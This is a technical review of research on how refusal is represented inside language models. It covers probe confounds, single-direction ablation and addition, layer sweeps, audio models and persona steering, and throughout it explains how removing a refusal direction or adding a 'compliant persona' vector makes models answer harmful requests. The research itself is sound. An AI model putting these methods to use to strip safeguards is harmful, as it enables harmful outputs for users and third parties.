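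The difference in means at the end of the instruction gave a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the last post-instruction token gave a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average similarity of only about 0.1. For comparison, the average similarity to the refusal direction was 0.57 for new prompts that the model refused and −0.14 for those it accepted.

Low similarity alone doesn't prove that the directions do different things, and adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each prompt with a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless prompts moved the answer from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction changed the model's assessment of the prompt,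 whereas the refusal direction mainly made a negative reply more likely.

The token position at which activations are cached therefore affects what a researcher finds. With the same model and largely the same prompts, a difference in means taken at the end of the instruction mostly captures harmfulness, while one taken at the last post-instruction token mostly captures refusal. A natural explanation is that the model turns its assessment of the request into a choice of reply at the post-instruction tokens. Consistent with this, removing these tokens sharply reduced refusal rates.

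The division is not clean, however. Miao and colleagues trained refusal probes at both the end of the user's turn and the final position before the reply. At their chosen layers, the final-position probes scored only slightly higher, with 0.998 versus 0.988 in Llama and 0.990 versus 0.981 in Qwen. Refusal was thus almost as predictable before the reply section of the template began, perhaps because harmfulness alone predicts refusal well on most prompts.

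Information about harm was also available at the last post-instruction token, the position that Zhao and colleagues associate with refusal. Ifebi and colleagues trained harmfulness probes there, and for most languages the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. It stayed high even in some languages where the models often complied with harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues describe their own result as an existence proof, and they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

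### Differences between prompt sets

Like a difference in means, a probe picks up whatever separates the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts are short commands and the harmless ones are long questions, the probe may separate them by length and phrasing alone. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how much harmfulness probes depend on such cues, using probes trained to separate benchmarks of harmful prompts from ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases also exceeded 95 percent for most dataset pairs.

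The probes did badly on datasets they were not trained on. A Llama-3.1-70B probe trained on Alpaca and one set of forbidden questions had learned to recognise those questions rather than harm in general, and it recognised only 0.4 percent of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, another safety benchmark.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of prompts with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B correctly labelled only 20.6 percent of these altered AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the figure rose to 96.0 percent. The probe was evidently responding to the typical phrasing of harmful benchmark prompts. In PCA plots for three models, the altered prompts also lay close to the harmful originals.

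These errors appeared throughout the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes on the first, middle and last layers were 97.9, 99.6 and 99.5 percent accurate on familiar datasets but only 23 to 42 percent accurate on AdvBench. Results were similar for base models, which had no chat training. High probe accuracy at a layer is therefore not evidence that safety training created a harm detector there.

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mainly learn superficial patterns. This is convincing for probes trained on these datasets, but less so for probes in general. When asked directly, the same kinds of models classified prompts as harmful or harmless with at least 96.5 percent accuracy. The models could therefore tell the two apart, but the probes could separate their training data without using that distinction.

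Tsatsos tested the probes on a harder task using XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, a safe prompt about how to kill a Python process is paired with an unsafe one about how to kill a person. Probes on four base models beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, so they were using more than the words. On prompts from other sources, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

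Looking at individual words can expose some of these shortcuts. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), the words with the highest scores on harmfulness probes included "say", "top" and "stopped".

### Controls

Matched prompts rule out particular explanations for a probe's success. XSTest's pairs share alarming words, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting "kill". Ifebi and colleagues matched sentence structure and length by replacing the harmful phrases in each prompt with harmless ones, but a probe could still identify the harmless version from words like "peace" and "support". No pair can match completely, because a harmful request must differ in some way from a harmless one.

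Holding out whole categories tests whether a probe has learned more than the vocabulary of its training topics. Tsatsos divided XSTest into eight groups, each containing related safe and unsafe prompts, then trained a probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth. He also chose the layer using only the seven training groups. Reporting the best of 32 layers on the test prompts would overstate the probe's performance, because some layers do well by luck.

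With 256 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, a linear classifier can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if they are random. To check how much of a score comes from chance, the researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and measures the AUC on held-out prompts. An average well above 0.5 means that the procedure itself inflates the score. This control can't detect whether a probe relies on topic or style rather than harm, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and topic or style.

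Tsatsos measured how far the direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated when developers trained a base model further, and found rotations of 17 to 35 degrees. As a different baseline, he built 38 control directions from real labels unrelated to safety. In models trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, these rotated by comparable amounts, so the rotation alone does not show that training specifically altered how those models represent safety. The original probes also kept working, with AUC on XSTest changing by between −0.011 and +0.027. A drop in cosine similarity between two models' directions is therefore weak evidence that the later model has lost the information.

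### Information the model may not use

Even with good controls, a probe can detect information that the rest of the network does not use, and its weights can favour such information.

Suppose one coordinate averages 10 on harmful prompts and 4 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 3 within each group. A second averages 1.0 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the best linear probe weights each by its gap divided by its variance. That gives 6/9, or about 0.67, for the first and 0.2/0.0004, or 500, for the second. The probe therefore relies almost entirely on a small but very consistent difference, whether or not any later layer uses it. The difference in means is (6, 0.2), which points almost entirely along the first coordinate.

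The probe directions in *EmoRSS* show that a high AUC doesn't guarantee a causal effect. Miao and colleagues compared adding each probe direction to the activations with adding a random direction. In Llama, the probe direction raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 6.8 percentage points, while the random one lowered it by 1.6. In Qwen, where the probe's AUC was 0.990, both raised it by 2.6 points, from 6.3 to 8.9 percent. Subtracting the probe direction in Qwen should have reduced refusals, but the rate rose to 8.3 percent, the same as for the random direction.

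The probe direction shifted Qwen's first-token probabilities more than the random direction did, and a direction built from 32 autoencoder features changed Qwen's full replies as expected. The intervention was small, at one standard deviation of the normal projections, so a stronger one might have distinguished the effect of the probe direction from that of the random direction.

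## Removing and adding a single direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether a model's refusals depend on a particular direction. In each of 13 open chat models, they found one direction that made the model answer harmful requests when removed and refuse harmless ones when added. They concluded that refusal "is mediated by a single direction", and much of the later research builds on or disputes that conclusion.

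### The search for a circuit

The project began as a search for a circuit, a set of attention heads and neurons that together produce refusal. In December 2023, *Refusal mechanisms* described the first experiments, on Llama 2 7B. The researchers wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests that all began "Tell me how to make a" and differed only in the object. They cached the activations from a harmful request and copied some of them into a run on a harmless one, a technique called activation patching.

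Copying the outputs of six attention heads at one post-instruction token was enough to make the model refuse to explain how to make a pie. Doubling the heads' contribution made the refusals more explicit.

The reverse experiment, which tried to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, failed. In a comment on the post, Arditi reported two attempts, one that gave the six heads their outputs from a harmless request and one that ablated the heads. The model still refused strongly both times, so other parts of the network must also have been able to trigger refusal. But the researchers also computed a direction by averaging the difference between the heads' outputs on harmful and harmless requests, and subtracting it from the residual stream at layers 5 to 10 did suppress refusal.

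The group later found the rough outline of a circuit but learned little from it, according to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 preview of the paper. They turned to a simpler hypothesis, that many harmful requests produce the same signal in the residual stream and that this signal makes the model refuse. If so, erasing the signal should prevent refusal and injecting it should cause refusal.

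The second prediction was less surprising, because in 2023 Zou and colleagues had already raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points in another model, Vicuna 13B, by adding a harmfulness direction. Rimsky and colleagues had used a refusal direction to change a model's multiple-choice answers, but this did not stop the model refusing in open-ended replies. The new result in 2024 was that removing one direction could stop those refusals.

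### Models and prompts

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues divided their prompts into three groups:

| Purpose | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the candidate directions | 128 | 128 |
| Choosing one candidate | 32 | 32 |
| Testing the chosen direction | 100 | 100 |

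The harmful test prompts came from JailbreakBench, a benchmark that covers ten categories of harm, including fraud, malware and physical harm.

The separate test prompts matter because the highest score among many candidates is usually partly due to luck. The same is true when choosing the best layer for a probe.

### How the procedure chooses a direction

Arditi and colleagues had one candidate direction for each layer and post-instruction token. They gave each candidate three scores, using the 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts set aside for choosing a direction.

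The bypass score is the average refusal metric on harmful prompts while the candidate is ablated throughout the model, so a low score means ablation has made refusal unlikely. The procedure picks the candidate with the lowest bypass score among those that pass three filters.

The first filter requires an induce score above 0, which corresponds to a refusal probability above 50 percent. The induce score is the average refusal metric on harmless prompts after the candidate direction is added at its own layer. This filter excludes directions that are necessary for refusal but do not cause it when added.

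The second filter limits side effects. Ablating the candidate should barely change the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts. The researchers measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = sum of p(t) × log( p(t) / q(t) ) over all tokens t

Here p(t) is the probability of token t in the unmodified model and q(t) is its probability after ablation. The average divergence must be below 0.1. Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens and gives the first a probability of 90 percent. If ablation lowers this to 75 percent, the divergence is 0.07 and the candidate passes. At 70 percent, the divergence is 0.12 and the candidate fails. Without this filter, the procedure could pick a direction whose removal stops refusals only because it damages the model generally.

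The third filter excludes candidates from the last 20 percent of layers. Activations there are close to the model's output, so a difference in means may only be the direction that raises the score of a word such as "I". Removing that direction would stop the model from writing its usual opening without affecting whatever led it to refuse.

The following made-up candidates for a 32-layer model show how the filters interact.

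| Layer | Bypass score | Induce score | KL | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | −9 | 3 | 0.04 | excluded, too late in the network |
| 10 | −8 | 4 | 0.40 | excluded, too many side effects |
| 12 | −7 | −1 | 0.03 | excluded, does not induce refusal |
| 14 | −6 | 2 | 0.05 | chosen |
| 17 | −4 | 5 | 0.02 | passes, but ablation works less well |

The chosen candidate has only the fourth-best bypass score. A bypass score of −6 still corresponds to a refusal probability of about 0.25 percent.

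The effect of adding a direction does not depend on the first filter, which excludes any direction that fails to induce refusal on the validation prompts and so could make the experiment look circular. The preview *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* describes a version of the experiment in which the researchers chose directions only by how well removing them prevented refusal. Adding those directions still induced refusal.

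### Which layers it chose

The chosen layer varied widely between models, as this selection shows.

| Model | Chosen layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 21 of 80 | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 63% |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 63% |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 78% |

Qwen 72B's layer was just before the third filter's cut-off, which is layer 64 for an 80-layer model. The best token position also varied. The last token before the reply worked well for most models, but some did better with an earlier post-instruction token.

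The best directions in newer models come from similar depths. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) used the same kind of extraction and found them at layer 15 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

These numbers do not show that Llama 2 70B computes whether to refuse early and Qwen 72B late. The procedure reports only the selected candidate, and one many layers away could have scored almost as well. The filters also affect the selection, since they may exclude the best layer for bypassing refusal because of its side effects.

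### What removal and addition did

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all harmful test requests. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the chosen direction at every layer and token position, refusal rates fell sharply. Llama Guard 2 labelled many of the replies unsafe, so the models had not merely stopped using stock refusal phrases. The ablated models also scored close to the originals on most tests of general ability.

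The same projection can be made permanent in the model's weights, with an equivalent effect.

Adding the direction at its original layer made the models refuse harmless requests that they normally answer. In an example from the preview, Gemma 7B refused to list five books on machine learning on the grounds that doing so "would be unethical and potentially harmful". The refusal mentioned both the books and the subject, so the model had evidently interpreted the request correctly.

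Later studies found the same kinds of effects, but their size varied. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), ablating a difference-in-means direction raised the attack success rate from 1 to 65 percent in Qwen2.5 7B and from 20 to 80 percent in Qwen3 1.7B. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tested adding the direction at different strengths in three model families. Refusals of control prompts generally became more frequent, but the size of the increase varied by family.

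### Necessary and sufficient

Researchers often summarise the two results by calling the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the usual experimental meaning of these words. Activations are sufficient if copying them into a run that lacks the behaviour restores it, and necessary if replacing them in a run that has the behaviour breaks it.

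Adding a direction and removing it can give different results. Suppose a model has two internal signals, A and B, and refuses if either is present. Adding A to a harmless request causes a refusal, so A is sufficient. But if a harmful request produces both signals, the model still refuses after A is removed, because B is still there. The six attention heads in Llama 2 7B behaved like A.

If a model refuses only when both signals are present, removing A stops every refusal, so A is necessary, but adding A alone to a harmless request has no effect. The first filter would exclude such a direction.

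A refusal direction passes both tests. The simplest explanation is that different routes to refusal all pass through this direction, so removing it blocks them all. If components other than the six heads wrote to the same direction, this would also explain why ablating those heads failed while subtracting the direction worked.

However, more than one direction might pass both tests. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that several distinct directions control safety refusals about equally well.

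Both words also apply only to the conditions tested. The ablated Llama 2 70B still carried out very few HarmBench requests under its default system prompt, so removing the direction was not enough to make it comply with most of them.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as a worked example of this problem in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that a successful intervention supports the claim that changing these activations changes refusal under the tested conditions, but does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks. They also argue that average refusal rates cannot establish that a component is necessary, because necessity is a claim that a particular prompt would have got a different reply without it.

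The last objection is weaker for language models than for most systems that scientists study. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without the ablation and compare the replies. If the model always picks the most likely token, chance plays no part in the difference. The researcher must still decide what "without the direction" means, because setting the projection to 0 is only one way to remove the signal.

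### Why the result does not locate refusal

The chosen direction comes from one layer, such as layer 12 in Llama 3 8B, but the ablation removes it from all of them. This would remove the refusal signal whether layer 12 computes it, carries it forward from a much earlier layer, or merely gives the cleanest average of a signal that the model builds gradually from layer 8 to layer 20. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between these cases.

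The addition result is more local, because the researchers added the vector at only one layer. It shows that later layers can turn the added vector into a refusal, but not that the model normally creates the signal at that layer.

Ablation tests whether refusal depends on the direction anywhere in the network, while addition tests whether adding it at a single layer is enough to cause refusal. Calling the direction "necessary and sufficient" hides this difference in scope.

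### What "mediated" means

"Mediated" has a technical meaning in causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into the routes it takes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) defines a mediator as any intermediate step between an input cause and an output effect. The indirect effect is the part of the effect that passes through the mediator.

The cause is a change from a harmless request to a harmful one, the effect is refusal, and the proposed mediator is the projection onto the refusal direction. Suppose a model refuses 96 percent of harmful requests and 2 percent of harmless ones, so the total effect is 94 percentage points. To measure the indirect effect, a researcher could run the model on the harmful requests but set the projection to the value it would have for harmless ones. If the refusal rate fell to 10 percent, the projection would account for 86 of the 94 points.

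In the earlier three-number example, the mediation calculation would change the harmful mean's projection from 7 to the harmless value of 2, while directional ablation changes it to 0. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interpretability methods, treats ablation as a legitimate intervention for mediation analysis, so the word "mediated" is defensible. But the measured drop in refusal may be partly due to the unusual value of 0 rather than the loss of the harmful signal.

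It is also hard to divide an effect among several mediators. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that the standard estimate from activation patching is the sum of the component's own effect and an interaction term that depends on other parts of the network. In the model that needs both A and B, removing either one eliminates all refusals, so a researcher who tested each separately would credit each with the whole effect. Refusal may therefore depend on other directions even when removing one has a large effect.

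Joshi and colleagues examined the causal language in 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. "Mediates" was among the verbs they considered, and they cite the 2024 refusal paper as an example of a literature that often reports correlations in causal terms. That criticism seems too harsh for the paper's main claim, which rests on two interventions. The claim is well supported if "mediated by a single direction" means that one direction accounts for most of the effect under the tested conditions, but not if it means that refusal has no other representation.

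### The limits that Arditi and colleagues gave

Arditi and colleagues were more cautious than their title suggests. They described the work as an existence proof for such directions, not a study of the best way to find them, and acknowledged that their selection procedure relied on several heuristics. They also warned that the finding might not extend to untested models, particularly larger and proprietary ones.

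In the preview, the researchers wrote that they did not fully understand how the model computes the direction from harmful text, or how later layers turn it into a refusal. Their interventions act in the middle of this process and do not explain the steps before or after.

### Random directions as a control

Removing or adding any direction disturbs the network, so researchers usually repeat the experiment with a random direction to check whether it has the same effect.

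The effect of ablating random directions depends on the model. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* found that ablating up to 10 random directions did not change the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B. In Qwen3 1.7B, however, ablating random directions raised the attack success rate from 22 to 45 percent. Ablating the difference-in-means direction raised it to 80 percent, but general disruption of the model could explain part of that increase. Results from very small models are hard to interpret without a random-direction control.

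A random direction is also a fairly weak control for ablation. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, ablating one typically removes a component about 1.6 percent as long as the vector. Going by the cosine similarities that Epifantsev and colleagues measured for harmful prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the refusal direction removes a component roughly 20 times as long.

A harder test would remove a direction that is equally prominent in the activations but unrelated to refusal, such as the difference in means between questions about cooking and questions about history. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* comes closer to this test by including controls built from random sets of autoencoder features, as well as random directions. The features come from patterns in the model's own activations, so these controls are more realistic than random directions.

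The control with a random vector is stronger for addition than for removal, because the researcher can give the random vector the same length as the refusal vector. Both vectors then move the activations by the same distance, so any difference in the replies must come from their directions.

### A small replication

In *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, Leung (2026) repeated the experiment on models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. He used harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, and ran every intervention a second time with a random vector of the same length.

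He set the criteria for success before running any model. Ablation had to lower the refusal rate on harmful prompts by at least 50 percentage points from the baseline, and leave it at least 25 points below the rate with the random direction. Addition had to raise the refusal rate on harmless prompts by the same margins. He chose wide margins because he counted refusals by matching opening phrases, which he considered a crude measure.

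Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful test prompt at baseline, and in the first run it also refused 16 percent of the harmless ones. The best direction came from layer 14. Leung then repeated the procedure with a new sample of prompts and computed a new direction, which also came from layer 14.

| Refusal rate | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, refusal direction removed | 0% | 12% |
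| Harmful prompts, random direction removed | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless prompts, refusal direction added | 84% | 94% |
| Harmless prompts, random direction added | 9% | 19% |

Both runs met the criteria easily. The addition result is more convincing because matching the vectors' lengths makes no difference to ablation, which depends only on a vector's direction. Leung concludes only that one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off in this model. This does not prove that the model stores refusal along a single axis.

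Leung had first tried Gemma 3 1B, but it refused only about 40 percent of the harmful prompts before any intervention, so even eliminating every refusal could not have produced the required 50-point drop. He kept the threshold and recorded that the model could not be tested. The attempt therefore gives no evidence for or against a refusal direction in Gemma 3 1B.

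## Ablating one layer at a time

Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from every layer at once, so their experiment could not show which layers mattered. Researchers usually investigate this with a layer sweep. They intervene at the first layer, measure how far refusal falls, restore the model, and repeat this for each later layer. They then plot the effect against depth. The layer with the largest effect may not be where refusal is computed, as a small example shows.

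### A three-layer example

Suppose a model has three layers, and on a harmful request each one adds 2 along the refusal direction. The residual stream's projection onto that direction starts at 0 and rises to 2, 4 and then 6. The model refuses if the final projection is above 3.

A researcher can ablate this model one layer at a time in two ways. Component ablation sets one layer's output to zero. Directional ablation projects the refusal direction out of the residual stream just after one layer, which removes everything written along that direction up to that point.

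| Layer | Final projection after zeroing its output | Final projection after projecting the stream there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (refuses) | 4 (refuses) |
| 2 | 4 (refuses) | 2 (complies) |
| 3 | 4 (refuses) | 0 (complies) |

All three layers write the same amount. No layer appears to matter in the first sweep, although zeroing any two would leave 2 and stop the refusal. In the second sweep, the late layers appear to matter and the first layer does not, because the stream is a running total and a later projection deletes more of it.

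Sweeps of real models can look like the first column. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), ablating one attention layer at a time left refusal near its maximum for every layer except the input layer, where ablation probably damaged the model generally rather than refusal specifically.

The example also needs a layer that uses the signal. Suppose a fourth layer writes "start with an apology" along some other direction if the projection is above 3. Projecting out the refusal direction after layer 4 then has no effect, because the model has already acted on the signal. A directional sweep would show no effect at layer 1, a strong effect at layers 2 and 3, and none at layer 4. The effective band begins once enough of the signal has accumulated and ends once later layers have used it, so the layers inside the band need not do anything special.

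### Skipping the best layer

In the first step of the July 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researcher computed a separate difference in means for each of the 32 layers, using 297 harmful and 297 harmless prompts, and ablated each resulting direction only at its own layer. Ablation at layer 12 turned the most refusals into compliant replies. This is the same layer that Arditi and colleagues' procedure had selected for Llama 3 8B.

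The researcher then compared three broader ablations on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench.

| What the ablation removed | Attack success rate | Average refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| The layer-12 direction, at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction, at that layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| The same, but with layer 12 skipped | 98% | −0.96 |

Skipping the best layer made no difference. The researcher concluded that the model mediates refusal redundantly across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

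That may be true, but the experiment would probably have given the same result without any redundancy. In the three-layer example, if we ablate the direction after layers 1 and 3 but not after layer 2, the projection is 0 after layer 1, rises to 2 and then 4, and returns to 0 before the fourth layer reads it. If layer 2 instead wrote the whole +6 and the other two layers wrote nothing, the projection would reach 6, but the ablation after layer 3 would still return it to 0. The model complies whether layer 2 writes a third of the signal or all of it.

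In Llama, the same thing would happen if the directions at layers 12 and 13 are similar, which is likely for adjacent layers. Whatever layer 12 wrote would remain for one more layer until the next ablation removed it. Zeroing layer 12's output would better test whether that layer is necessary. In the example, zeroing layer 2's output would leave a projection of 4 if the three layers contribute equally and 0 if layer 2 is the only source.

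After the hand check for false matches, the true success rates were also at or near 100 percent, so the difference between 97 and 98 percent can't be used to tell whether one ablation removed more of the signal than another.

The refusal scores differ, however. If they are log-odds, as in Arditi and colleagues' metric, −3.67 corresponds to a refusal probability of about 2.5 percent and −0.98 to about 27 percent. The replies look alike because the model always picked the most likely token, and when a refusal opening has a probability of 27 percent, another token is usually more likely. Removing one direction everywhere therefore suppressed refusal more thoroughly than removing 32 different ones, possibly because the separate directions only partly overlap, so some of the component along the layer-12 direction could return in later layers.

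All of this comes from one model with 8 billion parameters. The researcher named a replication on other model families as the next step.

### How narrow the band can be

In an online discussion of the 2024 work, Arditi wrote that his group had ablated the direction at every layer for simplicity, but had since found that ablating it at two or three middle layers could be enough. He took this as a sign that the model "reads" the direction in one local region.

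Another participant tried this on models from the Qwen family and found that ablating one to three layers had only a minimal effect. Matching the effect of ablating every layer took seven or more. Arditi responded with a sweep on Qwen 1.8B, which has 24 layers. He ablated the direction from a starting layer through the last layer, then repeated this with later and later starting layers. Starting anywhere in roughly the first half of the network worked about equally well, and starting much later had little effect. The effect fell off over about four layers, and ablating only those was roughly as effective as ablating all 24.

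This sweep is more informative than the one-layer version because nothing can restore the signal after the starting layer. If refusal depended only on the projection at the end of the network, as in the first version of the three-layer example, ablation would work even with a very late start. A very late start did not work, so by that depth the model must already have converted the signal into a form that the ablation does not remove. The result shows where later layers use the direction, but not where the model computes it.

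These experiments were informal and described in little detail, and the participants did not settle why their results differed. They may have chosen their layers differently, and Arditi's group had worked with more model families.

### A sweep through an audio model

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) ran a more formal sweep on models that accept speech. Such a model consists of an audio encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use, and a text language model that has usually already had safety training. Foo and Lee asked whether refusal of a spoken request depends on the audio part or on the text model.

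They turned 588 harmful prompts and 588 matched benign ones into synthetic speech. At each site they computed a difference in means, removed that direction at that site only, and measured the change in what they call the refusal margin:

G = log( P(refusal openings) / P(compliance openings) )

The probabilities are for the first token of the reply. Refusal openings include "I" and "Sorry", and compliance openings include "Sure" and "Here". Unlike Arditi and colleagues' refusal metric, the margin uses only the probabilities of refusal and compliance openings. Each direction was tested on four categories of harm that were not used to compute it.

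In Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language model has 28 layers, the average changes on harmful requests were as follows.

| Where the direction was removed | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Projector | −0.013 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

The margin started at 6.85, which means a refusal opening was about 940 times as likely as a compliance opening. Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the margin to −0.25, which slightly favours compliance. Random directions changed it by at most 0.02 at any site. The effect rose from layer 14, peaked between layers 15 and 18, and was still about half its maximum at layer 26. It therefore covered a broad band of layers rather than a single refusal layer, and it rose and fell much as it did in the four-layer example.

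The audio still seems to matter despite the near-zero result at the projector. When Foo and Lee zeroed the encoder's entire output, the margin fell by 4.7, though they tried this on only 16 clips. Information about the request must pass through the projector, but apparently not along the directions they tested there. Removing a 16-dimensional subspace at the projector had at most 2 percent of the effect of ablation at layer 16. They also computed a direction from text prompts using only the language model. Removing it while the full model processed speech reproduced 99 percent of the layer-16 effect. The full model therefore seems to have inherited this part of its refusal behaviour from the text model, although every clip was a word-for-word reading of a written prompt, which makes such a transfer easier.

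The sweep also shows that a direction can work well as a probe at a layer where ablating it has comparatively little effect. Projecting onto each layer's direction separated harmful from benign prompts almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.997, at every language-model layer in the sweep. This was true even at layer 8, where removing the direction had about one seventieth of the effect it had at layer 16.

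Foo and Lee then removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, and the margin fell by 6.01. One explanation they consider is that later layers repair the damage when only one early layer loses its direction. They point out that the test can't establish this, because layer 15 has a large effect by itself. The three-layer example supports their caution. Projecting the stream after layers 1 and 2 leaves 2, just as projecting after layer 2 alone does, because the last projection removes everything before it. A joint ablation ending at layer 15 should therefore resemble an ablation at layer 15 alone, whether or not later layers repair the damage.

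#### The choice of benign prompts

The figure of −7.10 has a serious weakness. The harmful prompts were ordinary commands, while the benign ones came from templates, so the direction may partly separate commands from templates. When Foo and Lee recomputed it with naturally written benign prompts from XSTest, the effect at layer 16 shrank to −1.79, about a quarter of the original and well below the 3.55 they used to define the band. The effect at layer 8 was −0.03, so layer 16 still mattered far more.

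It is unclear how far to trust the remaining −1.79. XSTest's safe prompts deliberately sound alarming, which makes them a demanding comparison and could account for some of the drop. However, as another control, Foo and Lee computed eight directions that separated one group of benign prompts from another. Removing these changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most, so at least one direction unrelated to harm had as large an effect as the XSTest direction. The location of the band looks much more certain than the size of the effect.

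#### From the margin to the reply

The other models also showed large effects in the middle or late layers and small ones at the audio interface. The written replies varied much more, as the results for the four models with held-out tests show.

| Model | Margin before ablation | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
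| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

A high starting margin probably explains part of this. Ultravox's margin could fall by 7.69 and still lean strongly towards refusal. But the starting margin does not fully explain the results, since DeSTA started lower than Ultravox and never gave a harmful answer. The starting margins and the changes also come from separate runs, so subtracting one from the other only roughly estimates each model's final margin. A sweep that records only the first token can find the layers where the margin is most sensitive but still predict poorly what the model will write.

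The shape of the curve can also depend on the kind of request. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports different layer profiles for two components of the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B.

### Restoring refusal under a persona

Sweeps can also test where adding a direction works. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) first suppressed refusal with a "compliant persona" direction, the difference in mean activations between prompts that told the model to be forthcoming and prompts that told it to be evasive. Adding this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B cut the refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4 to 1.6 percent. With the persona direction still in place, they then tried to restore refusal at various depths, making one further change at a time.

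| Further change | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Add the refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% |
| Add the refusal direction at layer 22 | 42.8% |
| Add the refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% |
| Remove the persona direction at layer 18 | 1.9% |
| Remove the persona direction at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| Remove the persona direction at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| Remove the persona direction at layer 24 | 49.8% |
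| Remove a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% |

Restoring the refusal direction partly worked at late layers but not at the early one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the persona had lowered refusal from 69.0 to 31.9 percent. Adding the direction at layer 22 brought refusal back to 69.6 percent, while adding it at layer 14 lowered it further, to 23.0 percent. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes refusal but that the persona blocks its expression in the late layers.

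The order of the interventions explains much of this pattern. A refusal signal at layer 14 has to persist through the later addition of the persona vector, whereas one at layer 22 arrives after the persona has already had some of its effect. Removing the persona direction at layer 18 could hardly help, because the researchers had not added the vector yet. Removing it at layer 20 deletes the vector immediately after they add it, so the near-complete recovery there is close to guaranteed.

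Layers 22 and 24 are more informative. By layer 24, removing the persona direction restored only about half of the refusals, so the layers in between must have turned part of the persona's influence into something other than that direction. The directional sweeps show the same fading for refusal itself.

The failure at layer 14 may also have another cause. Llama Guard labelled 98.1 percent of those replies unsafe, but their average StrongREJECT score was 0.008 out of 1, and a judge of leaked harmful detail gave them 0.01 out of 3. The replies contained almost nothing harmful and may not have been proper answers. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition might introduce a separate failure. They checked several conditions for coherence on 50 harmless prompts, but not early addition.

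The experiment shows that a model can stop refusing without having its refusal direction ablated. The persona and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 in Llama, so the persona direction is not simply the reverse of the refusal direction, although adding a long enough vector with even this much overlap would lower the projection onto the refusal direction somewhat. Because the researchers chose layer 20, the result doesn't establish that personas normally act there. A persona set by a system prompt could influence the residual stream from the first layers on, and a layer sweep with that kind of persona would be a better test of where it affects refusal.

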